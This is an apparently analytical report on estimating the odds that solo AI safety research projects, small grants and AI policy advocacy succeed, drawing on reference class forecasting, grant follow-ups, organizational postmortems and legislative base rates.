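2. For each one, divide the time it took by the time its planners had expected. Kahneman and Tversky recommend comparing percentage overruns because very different projects can have similar ones.
3. Put the results in order, counting abandoned projects as the longest.
4. Decide how sure the date needs to be, and find the multiple of planned time within which that share of projects finished.
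5. Multiply the new plan by that figure.
6. Adjust for what is different about this project, but only as far as such judgements have proved accurate before.

Suppose a researcher plans a six-month project starting on 1 January 2027 and has collected the records of 20 one-person research projects. The figures are invented.

| Time taken, relative to plan | Projects finished by then | Share | Date for the new project |
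|---|---|---|---|
| As planned or less | 4 | 20% | End of June 2027 |
| Up to 1.25 times | 8 | 40% | Mid-August 2027 |
| Up to 1.5 times | 12 | 60% | End of September 2027 |
| Up to 2 times | 16 | 80% | End of December 2027 |
| Up to 3 times | 18 | 90% | End of June 2028 |
| Never finished | 2 | – | – |

The researcher should promise the end of June only if a 20% chance of keeping the promise is acceptable. For an 80% chance, the researcher should promise the end of December, which is twice as far away. Confidence in any date should not exceed 90%, because two of the 20 projects never finished. Leaving those two out would have inflated the estimate for the end of December to 89%.

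The last step usually changes little. Say that the finished projects took 1.5 times as long as planned on average, but this one looks simpler and the researcher's instinct is 1.1 times. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the forecaster would correctly say which of two cases will turn out higher. If the answer is a share *p* of the time, 2*p* − 1 is a rough measure of how far to trust the forecaster's instinct. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.2, and should move a fifth of the way from the average towards the instinct:

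1.5 + 0.2 × (1.1 − 1.5) = 1.42

That takes about two weeks off a six-month project. *Planning Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends ignoring a project's special features. This is simpler, but it would have misled the students with the computer exercise. They usually finished work about a day before the deadline, and Buehler and colleagues note that predictions based on that habit alone would have been far too pessimistic.

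Twenty projects is also a small sample. With 16 of 20 finished within twice the planned time, the true share could easily be from about 60% to 90%. Most people working alone will struggle to find even 20, because few researchers write down their original plans and those who abandon a project rarely announce it.

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Later tests have been encouraging but narrow. Using data from real projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted both time and cost more accurately than common methods based on simulation or on tracking a project's progress. Most of the experience with the method comes from construction, where many bridges and roads are similar. The method should also remove much of the average bias from research timetables, but the study of the computer exercise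 is a reason to expect less improvement in individual predictions.

### Does AI make the old records useless?

AI tools have changed the work, but people have been poor judges of how much time the tools save. This weakens an objection applicants may raise, that past projects were slow because people had to write the code themselves.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still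 believed it had saved them 20%.

A programmer who correctly estimated that a job would take 100 hours without AI would have planned for 76 hours with it and needed 119, an overrun of more than half. The programmers were good at telling which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of a new tool because they had no record of its past effects to consult.

The slowdown that METR found in its first trial has probably ended. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they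 didn't want to do without it.

Later estimates of the speedup from AI are higher, but none comes from a trial comparing work with and without it. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with a coding tool and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People use AI partly for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because this compares two AI models,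 the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project. If coding takes 40% of a twelve-month project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project still takes almost nine months. Checking the results may also take longer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but code review became a bottleneck that limited the gain in finished software. A researcher working alone also has to review the code.

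The best reference class is recent projects whose planners had similar AI tools. They had already subtracted the time they hoped to save from their plans, so their overruns show how realistic those hopes were. Older projects are still useful for estimating the parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for a legislator's reply.

### When lateness becomes failure

An AI safety project that runs six months late can lose most of its value even if the work is good, whereas a student who hands in a thesis three weeks late usually still gets a degree.

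The most direct danger of an overrun is running out of money. One independent researcher reported an income of $90,000 a year. At that rate, six extra months cost $45,000, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. An employee whose project is late normally keeps getting paid, but someone living on a grant may have to take a job and leave the work unfinished. Applicants can reduce this risk by asking for enough money to last until the 80% date, and funders can help by deciding on extensions before the first grant ends.

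The models may also change during a project. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year and 32-fold in eighteen months. A researcher who tests a safety method on the best model available in January may have to repeat the tests by December, or may find that the weakness the method was meant to fix no longer exists. METR's second trial had a similar problem when programmers became unwilling to work without the tools it was designed to evaluate.

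Finally, a delay of a few months can let a laboratory working on a similar method finish before the solo researcher. The researcher's work can still have some counterfactual impact, for instance if it independently confirms the laboratory's results or makes public what the laboratory kept private. A policy advocate has a stricter deadline, because a draft rule that arrives after the vote may be useless until legislators return to the subject.

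Because of these dangers, the first level of success should mean finishing while the result still matters, not just finishing eventually. In the invented record of 20 projects, 90% eventually finished, but only 60% did so within one and a half times the planned time. If the result of the new six-month project will matter only until the end of September, nine months after it starts, its chance of finishing in time is 60%, and the chances of adoption and influence have to be multiplied by 60% instead of 90%.

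However, it is sometimes better to wait. If better models will soon do much of the work, a researcher who starts six months later might finish at almost the same time and spend less money. Waiting makes sense for a large set of routine experiments, but not for advice on a decision that a government will make next month.

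## How have small AI safety grants and new organizations turned out?

The best base rate for a researcher seeking a year of funding would come from the outcomes of people who have already had such grants. Few funders have followed up on them. The best-known follow-up covers 23 grants, and most other records are funders' and training programmes' reports on their own results.

### A review of 23 grants

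*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) reviews the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums for each one and judged whether the project had done as well as expected. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
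|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The success rate depends on what happened to the six grantees who left little trace. If they all failed, 11 of 23 grants succeeded, or 48%. If we leave them out, the rate is 11 of 17, or 65%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than either. The share of the money that went to successful grants, 41%, is closest to his range.

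Sempere was first inclined to count grants with no public information about their results as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or just hard to find. Still, people with a success to show have more reason to put it online, so the six grants without public information probably did worse than the other 17. That would put the true success rate for this group between 48% and 65%. The success rate of future grants is much less certain, because with only 17 judged cases, luck alone could easily move the result by 20 percentage points.

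These successes were also modest. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, received $39,000. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this result better than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, stayed open and later covered its own costs, a result he rated as expected. These grants reached the first or second of the four levels of success described earlier, so neither 48% nor 65% is a base rate for the higher levels.

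Individuals did better than organizations, though there were few organizations to compare. Most individuals with a research direction did well. The rest seemed to have vaguer plans, though Sempere admitted he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do had significantly better results. This fits the finding that founders do better after an earlier success, and it suggests that people should show what they can do before asking for money, though that is hard for anyone who can't afford to work unpaid.

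The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its departing chair. As applications piled up, the chair stopped requiring detailed reports on grants and allowed some grants to stay private. The chair's best guess was that the fund had done a lot of good, and seven grantees stood out, including Miles. But calculating a success rate would also require a count of the failures. One manager planned to check on past grantees when they applied again, which would miss anyone who had given up.

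*Closing the LTFF* explains why the managers left but doesn't assess the grants. Nobody seems to have repeated Sempere's evaluation on the fund's later work, and the 23 grants he covered are less than 3% of the total. The record may improve under the fund's successor, since EA Funds has promised quarterly public reports that include assessments of impact. It expects the payoffs from the new fund's grants to be skewed.

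### What ACX grantees said, and what happened later

The blogger Scott Alexander has followed up more grants than Sempere did. His ACX Grants programme funded 40 projects in late 2021 and 33 in early 2024, for about $3 million in total. Only some concerned AI safety, and the others ranged from deworming drugs to lawsuits against chicken farms. But many resembled ambitious solo projects in that one person or a tiny team had a bold plan and little money.

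After the first year, Alexander asked grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". The 33 ratings he published average 6.7, with 24 above 5, four at 5 and five below 5.

Taken at face value, this means the grantees had been too pessimistic when they applied, whereas researchers have found that business founders and students tend to be too optimistic. Alexander suggested that the grantees might have been too pessimistic, that they might be inflating their progress to look good, or that things might really have gone better than expected. Several grantees received much larger sums from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived donor that was then spending heavily, which gives some support to the last explanation. But the grantees were reporting to someone who might fund them again, and people can easily revise what they say they expected when nobody has written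 down a forecast. One team gave itself a 5 although it had found that its original plan probably wouldn't work.

Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) makes it possible to compare some of the early ratings with what happened later.

| Project | Own rating, 2022 | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software to check the design of drug trials | 10 | The team had switched to AI safety research |
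| Manifold, a prediction market site | 9 | More than 150,000 markets and several spin-offs |
| A candidate for professorships who planned to work on AI safety | 8 | Leading AI safety research at a university |
| Open-source vaccines | 6 | Mostly fizzled out, in Alexander's view |
| A journal for unconventional research | 6 | Closed |
| Research on how the brain represents precision | 1 | Dropped, with the money returned |

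The drug-trial team had made real progress when it gave itself a 10. It changed direction after the release of GPT-4 convinced its members that powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Another grantee lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank. If these people turn out to be useful in AI safety, the grants may have had a large effect that no forecast in the original applications would have included.

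Overall, Alexander leaned towards continuing, but he didn't think the results made that the obvious choice. He estimated that the start-ups among his grantees were worth about $50 million. An early investor might have owned 5% of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to start-ups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million. He didn't treat this as a real estimate, and much of the start-up value came from one company. The calculation also can't show how well the charities did, because it assumes they did as well as the start-ups.

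He was more confident about one kind of failure. When he had worried that a project would stall after an interesting intermediate result, he was almost always right. He was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, unproven start-ups, although Manifold was a striking exception.

### An incubator that set targets in advance

Unusually, the London AI safety incubator Catalyze published its targets before it began. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* aimed for at least 30% of the new organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Catalyze also hoped that together they would present at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. It asked for $635,000 to run the pilot and had raised about $130,000 when it settled on a reduced version.

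The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and produced eleven organizations, seven of which Catalyze listed with only one founder. They included a company building a tamper-proof box for AI hardware, a group protecting whistleblowers at AI laboratories, and several plans to automate safety research. The target required four of the eleven to raise more than $1 million. But only one of the ten that said how much they were seeking wanted that much, so the target was probably unrealistic from the start.

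The early results were far smaller. Catalyze highlighted three promising organizations. Luthien, which builds tools for keeping untrusted AI systems under control, had raised nearly $190,000 within two months. Coordinal Research had raised $110,000 but has since closed. Wiser Human, which studies how AI systems might get around safeguards, had raised $15,000. Participants estimated that the programme had sped them up by about 11 months on average, but they couldn't know how they would have done without it. Catalyze reported these results too early to test its one-year and two-year targets.

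### One grant that may pay for the rest

Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, gives budgets to experts called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects. Manifund considers Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, the most successful of these. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had ever made.

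Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* works out what the early money would be worth if donors had bought shares in the project's impact. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of the later grant:

0.20 × $160 million = $32 million, or about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023

53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6 million

That exceeds the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget to date. The result depends on the 20%, which is a guess. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for the $160 million, the amount credited to the grant falls below that budget. More importantly, the calculation measures money raised, not research results. A funder's decision to spend $160 million is evidence that informed people think the work is promising, but the work could still fail.

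Manifund thinks Timaeus, too, would probably have found money elsewhere. But in Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Timaeus's director recalls that Manifund's funding let the group start months earlier and made it easier to win over other funders. The counterfactual impact may be even smaller for small donors who come later. FutureSearch argues in *AI safety grant donor forecasts* that large institutional funding for the same researchers heavily dilutes these donors' impact.

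If Manifund's estimate is right, one of the 201 projects produced most of the measured value, so the payoffs so far look skewed, as they are in venture capital. Most of the projects are only a few years old and others may still do well, so a researcher can't use 1 in 201 as a base rate for great success.

### What fellows go on to do

MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, has trained about 450 researchers. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The 10% figure leaves out start-ups that closed, so it doesn't show how many of these researchers tried to found one.

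An alumni survey from 2025 has more detail. MATS (2026) breaks down the answers of 106 alumni by the most recent group they belonged to. Combining the smaller groups gives the following:

| Most recent group | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a leading conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 6.1 | 43 | 79% | 47% |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

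Earlier groups had more time to publish, which probably explains much of the difference. MATS regards the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to answer. It also followed up with fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 programme and reported weaker career outcomes. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found employment. Three-quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code.

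These figures help estimate whether a capable person will finish a piece of research. They are probably too high for someone working alone, because MATS gives fellows a mentor, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. They also don't measure how many of the papers mattered to anyone else.

### Three organizations that closed

Three founders have described in detail how their AI safety organizations ended. Their accounts help explain why projects fail, which success rates don't.

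#### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta, a machine learning engineer and former MATS fellow, left a job in 2024 to automate safety research. Mehta joined the Catalyze pilot and founded Coordinal with another participant, Jacques Thibodeau. A researcher would ask Coordinal's system to repeat an experiment from a paper with some change, and the system would set up the computers, write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

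The founders spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and got none. In April an investor who had turned them down earlier came back, and they raised $125,000. Mehta estimates that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest covers two San Francisco salaries for at most six months. The founders stopped working together in October. Mehta began working with a new partner in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026.

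Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made an early version of Coordinal's system obsolete and later gained features that Mehta had built separately. In early 2026, Mehta made a last attempt to prove the idea. Coordinal's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, roughly tripled in a month, using about $30,000 of computing, but newer AI models soon matched or beat those results. The app for researchers went worse, because the friend who tried it couldn't work out how to use it.

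Coefficient Giving was interested in automated replication of research and asked Mehta for a budget. Mehta requested $1 million for a year. The funder declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience, and Mehta, already burned out, shut the organization down. Another potential funder had turned the project down because Mehta wouldn't estimate how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Mehta had thought such numbers meaningless and expected funders to see the argument without them, but later regretted not compromising.

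Mehta concludes that small grants may do more harm than good if they keep a founder trying without paying for the work. Mehta also thinks the best evidence, the RE-Bench scores, should have come six to ten months earlier. Earlier scores might have attracted funding, but they would not have stopped the AI companies from building similar tools.

#### AISafety.com

Søren Elverlin left a software job and started a company to automate office work with GPT-3, an early language model. He planned to collect data from customers to help with alignment research, especially cases where the model failed at strategic thinking.

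In November 2021 Elverlin put the chance of success at 20%, and his colleagues agreed. In its application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave it $50,000, the company estimated a 60% chance of failure. The team could have believed both numbers if it saw a 20% chance of an outcome that was neither a success nor a failure. But a funder who subtracted 60% from 100% would have inferred a 40% chance of success, twice the team's own estimate.

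Elverlin also put in about $55,000 and took no salary. The company completed one small project for a large customer, which then chose its own internal team for the main project. Microsoft was also preparing to add language models to its office software. The research plan failed too, because experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the strategic weakness was only a limitation of the older model. Elverlin stopped in April 2023, after 18 months. He concluded that he could have expected obstacles, though each one was hard to predict.

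#### Arbital

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed Arbital in 2014 as a website for explaining difficult subjects and debating them. Alexei Andreev, the programmer he approached, looked for similar projects and found "a huge graveyard". As far as he could tell, none had succeeded, so he said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, mostly because of Yudkowsky's track record, as he recalls in *Arbital postmortem*.

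Andreev spent most of the first year building features for Yudkowsky, who was almost the only user. Two more people joined in 2016, and the company raised $300,000, mainly from investors who trusted Yudkowsky. Many people said they wanted to read clear explanations of mathematics, but hardly anyone was willing to write them. At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day. The team then switched to building a site for debating claims. Andreev burned out, his two colleagues left, and he gave up on a third version at the end of 2017.

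Arbital failed because it depended on volunteers doing hard work, a problem that could affect any similar site. Andreev still maintains that no earlier project had attempted anything as ambitious, which may be true. LessWrong preserved Arbital's pages by importing them in 2025.

#### What the cases have in common

| | Arbital | AISafety.com | Coordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money | $300,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
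| What the team built | A working website | Software that satisfied one customer | A working research system |
| What was missing | Writers | A buyer for the main product | Users and further funding |
| Did AI progress hurt it? | No | Yes | Yes |

All three teams could build software, but hardly anyone adopted it. They got through much of the first level described earlier and stopped at the second. An applicant who spends most of the proposal showing that the tool can be built may therefore be answering an easier question than whether people will use it. The estimate for a tool project also needs a separate probability that no AI company will release something similar first.

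Three cases can't show how common these problems are. Founders who are able and willing to explain a failure clearly may differ from those who quietly take another job. Those who do explain may also misjudge the causes, since nobody can rerun Coordinal with a better app or a larger grant.

### Why the record has gaps

People have good reasons not to publish failures. Sempere wrote a private assessment of each grant but released only two examples, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and partly because his judgements were speculative. Keeping the assessments private protects grantees, but it means later applicants can't learn from the most useful cases.

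Grantees are also less likely to report back as more time passes. In Alexander's 2025 follow-up, 13 of the 40 first-round grantees sent no update after three years, compared with 4 of the 33 second-round grantees after one year. Some of the requests for updates had gone to spam folders, and not all the silent grantees had failed. For example, one was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Alexander could find no trace of two of the four second-round projects that sent no update.

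These results include almost no rejected applicants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, so about 94% of applicants got no grant. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. As with venture-backed companies, the success rate among those chosen overstates the odds for someone still waiting to hear back. If half of the funded ACX projects succeeded, that would be about 3% of everyone who applied, though some of the others surely found money elsewhere or went ahead without it.

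Without a record of the people turned down, nobody can tell how much the money changed, either. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has written that many of the applicants it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. If most of them would end up in AI safety anyway, the 80% figure for MATS alumni would be much less impressive. Kidd thinks these applicants lack good alternatives, and that without such programmes many junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails.

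Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would help settle this, because selection is far from exact. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the group. Mentors rated only the people MATS accepted, so these figures understate how informative applications are. Even so, some applicants just below the cutoff would probably have done as well as those just above it.

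These records count views, papers, jobs and money, not effects on the risk of catastrophe, which are harder to observe. Alexander funded a survey on whether the public accepts medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The team finished it and published a good paper, but he couldn't tell whether the paper would change anyone's mind. Sometimes it is even unclear whether a project helps or harms. Other grantmakers told Alexander they had funded a lobbying organization that looked excellent from the outside, but they feared it was doing net harm by taking attention away from better ones.

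## How often do attempts to change AI policy succeed?

Before an advocate's draft rule for AI developers can have any effect, a legislator has to introduce it as a bill, the legislature has to pass it, and a president or governor usually has to sign it. Officials then have to enforce the law, and developers have to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Legislatures keep good records of the middle steps. The first and last steps are much harder to count, because nobody records the drafts that legislators ignore, and a law's effect depends on what developers would have done without it.

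### From bill to law

A 20% chance of adoption, once legislators' staff have taken up a draft, is far above the average for bills in the US Congress. The table shows what happened to the bills and joint resolutions of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). It combines the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for the first year, its *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the second, and the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

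| Stage | Number | Share of those introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,554 | 100% |
| Sent to the floor by a committee of the chamber where it began | 1,404 | 8.5% |
| Passed by that chamber | 962 | 5.8% |
| Became law | 274 | 1.7% |

Most bills never get out of committee. Of those that pass their first chamber, 28% become law. The president rarely blocks a bill, with 13 vetoes in two years compared with 274 laws. Laws also tend to come late, and 240 of the 274 date from the second year.

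The 1.7% is a poor guide to any particular bill. Members of Congress introduce many bills that they don't expect to pass, so serious attempts should do better than average. But many of the bills that became law were minor, such as one that named a veterans' clinic in Michigan and another that ordered commemorative coins for the Marine Corps. A rule that a powerful industry opposes should do worse than those. Some proposals also become law as part of a larger bill, while their original bills count as failures. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress's annual defence act included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

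None of the more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress became law, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count cited in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026). If each of 150 bills had an independent 1.7% chance of becoming law, there would be about an 8% chance that none did, so this is only weak evidence that AI bills do worse than others. For the next Congress, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted AI bill by December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

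State legislatures pass AI bills much more often. The table compares MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* with Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025).

| State AI bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Brookings, 2025 up to 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8% |

The two counts for 2025 differ so much partly because Brookings stopped counting halfway through the year, and probably also because it counted fewer kinds of bill as being about AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that state legislators were moving from broad frameworks to narrower bills built around transparency. Someone proposing a narrow disclosure rule could reasonably start from about 12%, but that is too high for a broad safety law.

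Very few of the 144 laws enacted in 2025 concern catastrophic risk. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) treats California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the first state AI safety measures. SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after negotiating changes.

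California did not pass an AI safety law in 2024 but did in 2025, so whether a forecast made in early 2024 was right depends on its deadline. It is harder to say whether SB 1047 itself failed, because it never took effect but may have made a milder bill easier to pass.

### What becomes of lobbying campaigns

Counts of bills leave out proposals that no legislator introduced and changes that agencies made on their own. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to include both. They drew a random sample of organizations from American lobbying disclosure reports, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002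 and followed each issue for about four years.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues (69%) | 58 issues (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 (13%) | 13 (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

Policy usually stayed the same, but it changed to some degree on 41% of issues within four years, a far higher rate than the 1.7% for bills. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Congress may consider dozens of bills on one issue and can settle it with a single law. The 41% also counts changes regardless of who wanted them, and on 22 of the issues rival groups were pushing for different changes. Every issue in the sample already had a professional lobbyist working on it, so an advocate whose idea has attracted nobody else is at an earlier stage and should expect worse odds.

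Spending more on lobbying usually made little difference. On issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare the sides, the one that spent more got what it wanted 52% of the time. One reason is that well-funded campaigns attract well-funded opponents. Money did help when a side had much more of it than its rivals, but such imbalances were uncommon.

The White House's position was a much better predictor. In the statistical model, a typical side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. A typical side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least some of it within two years, which fell to 6% if the administration was defending existing policy. Some of this could be because presidents prefer to join fights they expect to win. Even so, an advocate estimating the odds of a federal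 AI bill should find out where the White House stands before working out how much money each side has.

Most campaigns also take longer than a typical grant. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the two-year period the researchers first studied and continued after it. A one-year policy grant is therefore more likely to pay for part of a campaign than for its result, and a lack of change by the end of the year is only weak evidence that the campaign will fail.

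### Why the odds depend on timing

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, with significant changes outnumbering modest ones two to one after four years. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. Officials can attend to only a few issues at a time, so most policies stay as they are until an event or a new government makes one of them urgent. A proposal that had no chance a year earlier may then pass.

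An average over good and bad periods can therefore be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opening has a 30% chance of occurring during an advocate's project, and that a bill has a 20% chance of passing during an opening and almost none otherwise. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. A 6% forecast would be well calibrated over many such projects, but it is too low during an opening and too high the rest of the time. A forecaster who can recognize an opening early would have much better resolution.

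Openings for policy change are hard to recognize, as the recent history of American AI policy shows. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a time when OpenAI called for licensing powerful models and governments met for an AI safety summit. An advocate might have seen that as an opening, but the federal government later turned against regulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate. Opinion shifted again after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this shift as remarkable, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks.

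Congress responded unusually fast. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls this fast for Congress on any subject.

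The next steps were slower. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The same day, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI proposals in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

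By 4 December there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Main provisions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version |
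| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Three representatives, one of them Republican |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. An advocate could reasonably believe there is an opening now and still give each bill low odds, because the three compete with one another and Congress may pass a compromise or nothing.

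### Whose success is it?

If one of these bills passes, many people will be able to say they helped. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Encode AI and more than a dozen other organizations in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards, independent evaluations, and no weakening of strong state laws. The SAFE AI Act contains much of this. But the letter cites the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as the reasons to act, and these could have led legislators to the same ideas without the letter.

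Baumgartner and colleagues identified 2,221 major participants across their 98 issues, or about ten on each side of an average issue. Around 40% were government officials. If everyone on a winning side shared the credit equally, each would get about a tenth of it.

A group's share of the credit for a law is different from its counterfactual impact. If ten groups backed a bill that needed only six, it would have passed without any one of them. If it needed all ten, each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without it. A funder that backed several of these groups and added up their claims would count the same law once for each group it funded.

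For a single advocate, the quantity that matters is the chance that the bill passes *and* would have failed without that person. Adding an invented 5% chance of having been decisive to the earlier example gives:

| | Chance |
|---|---|
| There is an opening | 30% |
| The bill passes, if there is an opening | 20% |
| This person's work was decisive, if the bill passes | 5% |
| All three | 0.3% |

An application that gives a 6% chance of success could be right about the bill's chance of passing and still overstate the grant's chance of deciding the outcome by a factor of twenty. That chance is 0.3%, or 1% if the opening has already arrived. The 5% chance that the applicant's work was decisive, if the bill passes, is the hardest of the three estimates to make and varies most between people. It might be much higher for the only technical adviser to a bill's sponsor and far lower for the twentieth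 group to sign a letter. Advocates can also matter without deciding whether a bill passes, for example by getting a loophole closed or bringing the vote forward by a year.

There is some evidence of what small groups have done. One of the 98 issues was whether to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa over the objections of the companies that held the patents. ACT UP, a protest group that said it had no paid staff, supported the proposal. The drug industry's trade association, one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington, opposed it. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. However, ACT UP was one of many groups on the winning side, and they had the president's support.

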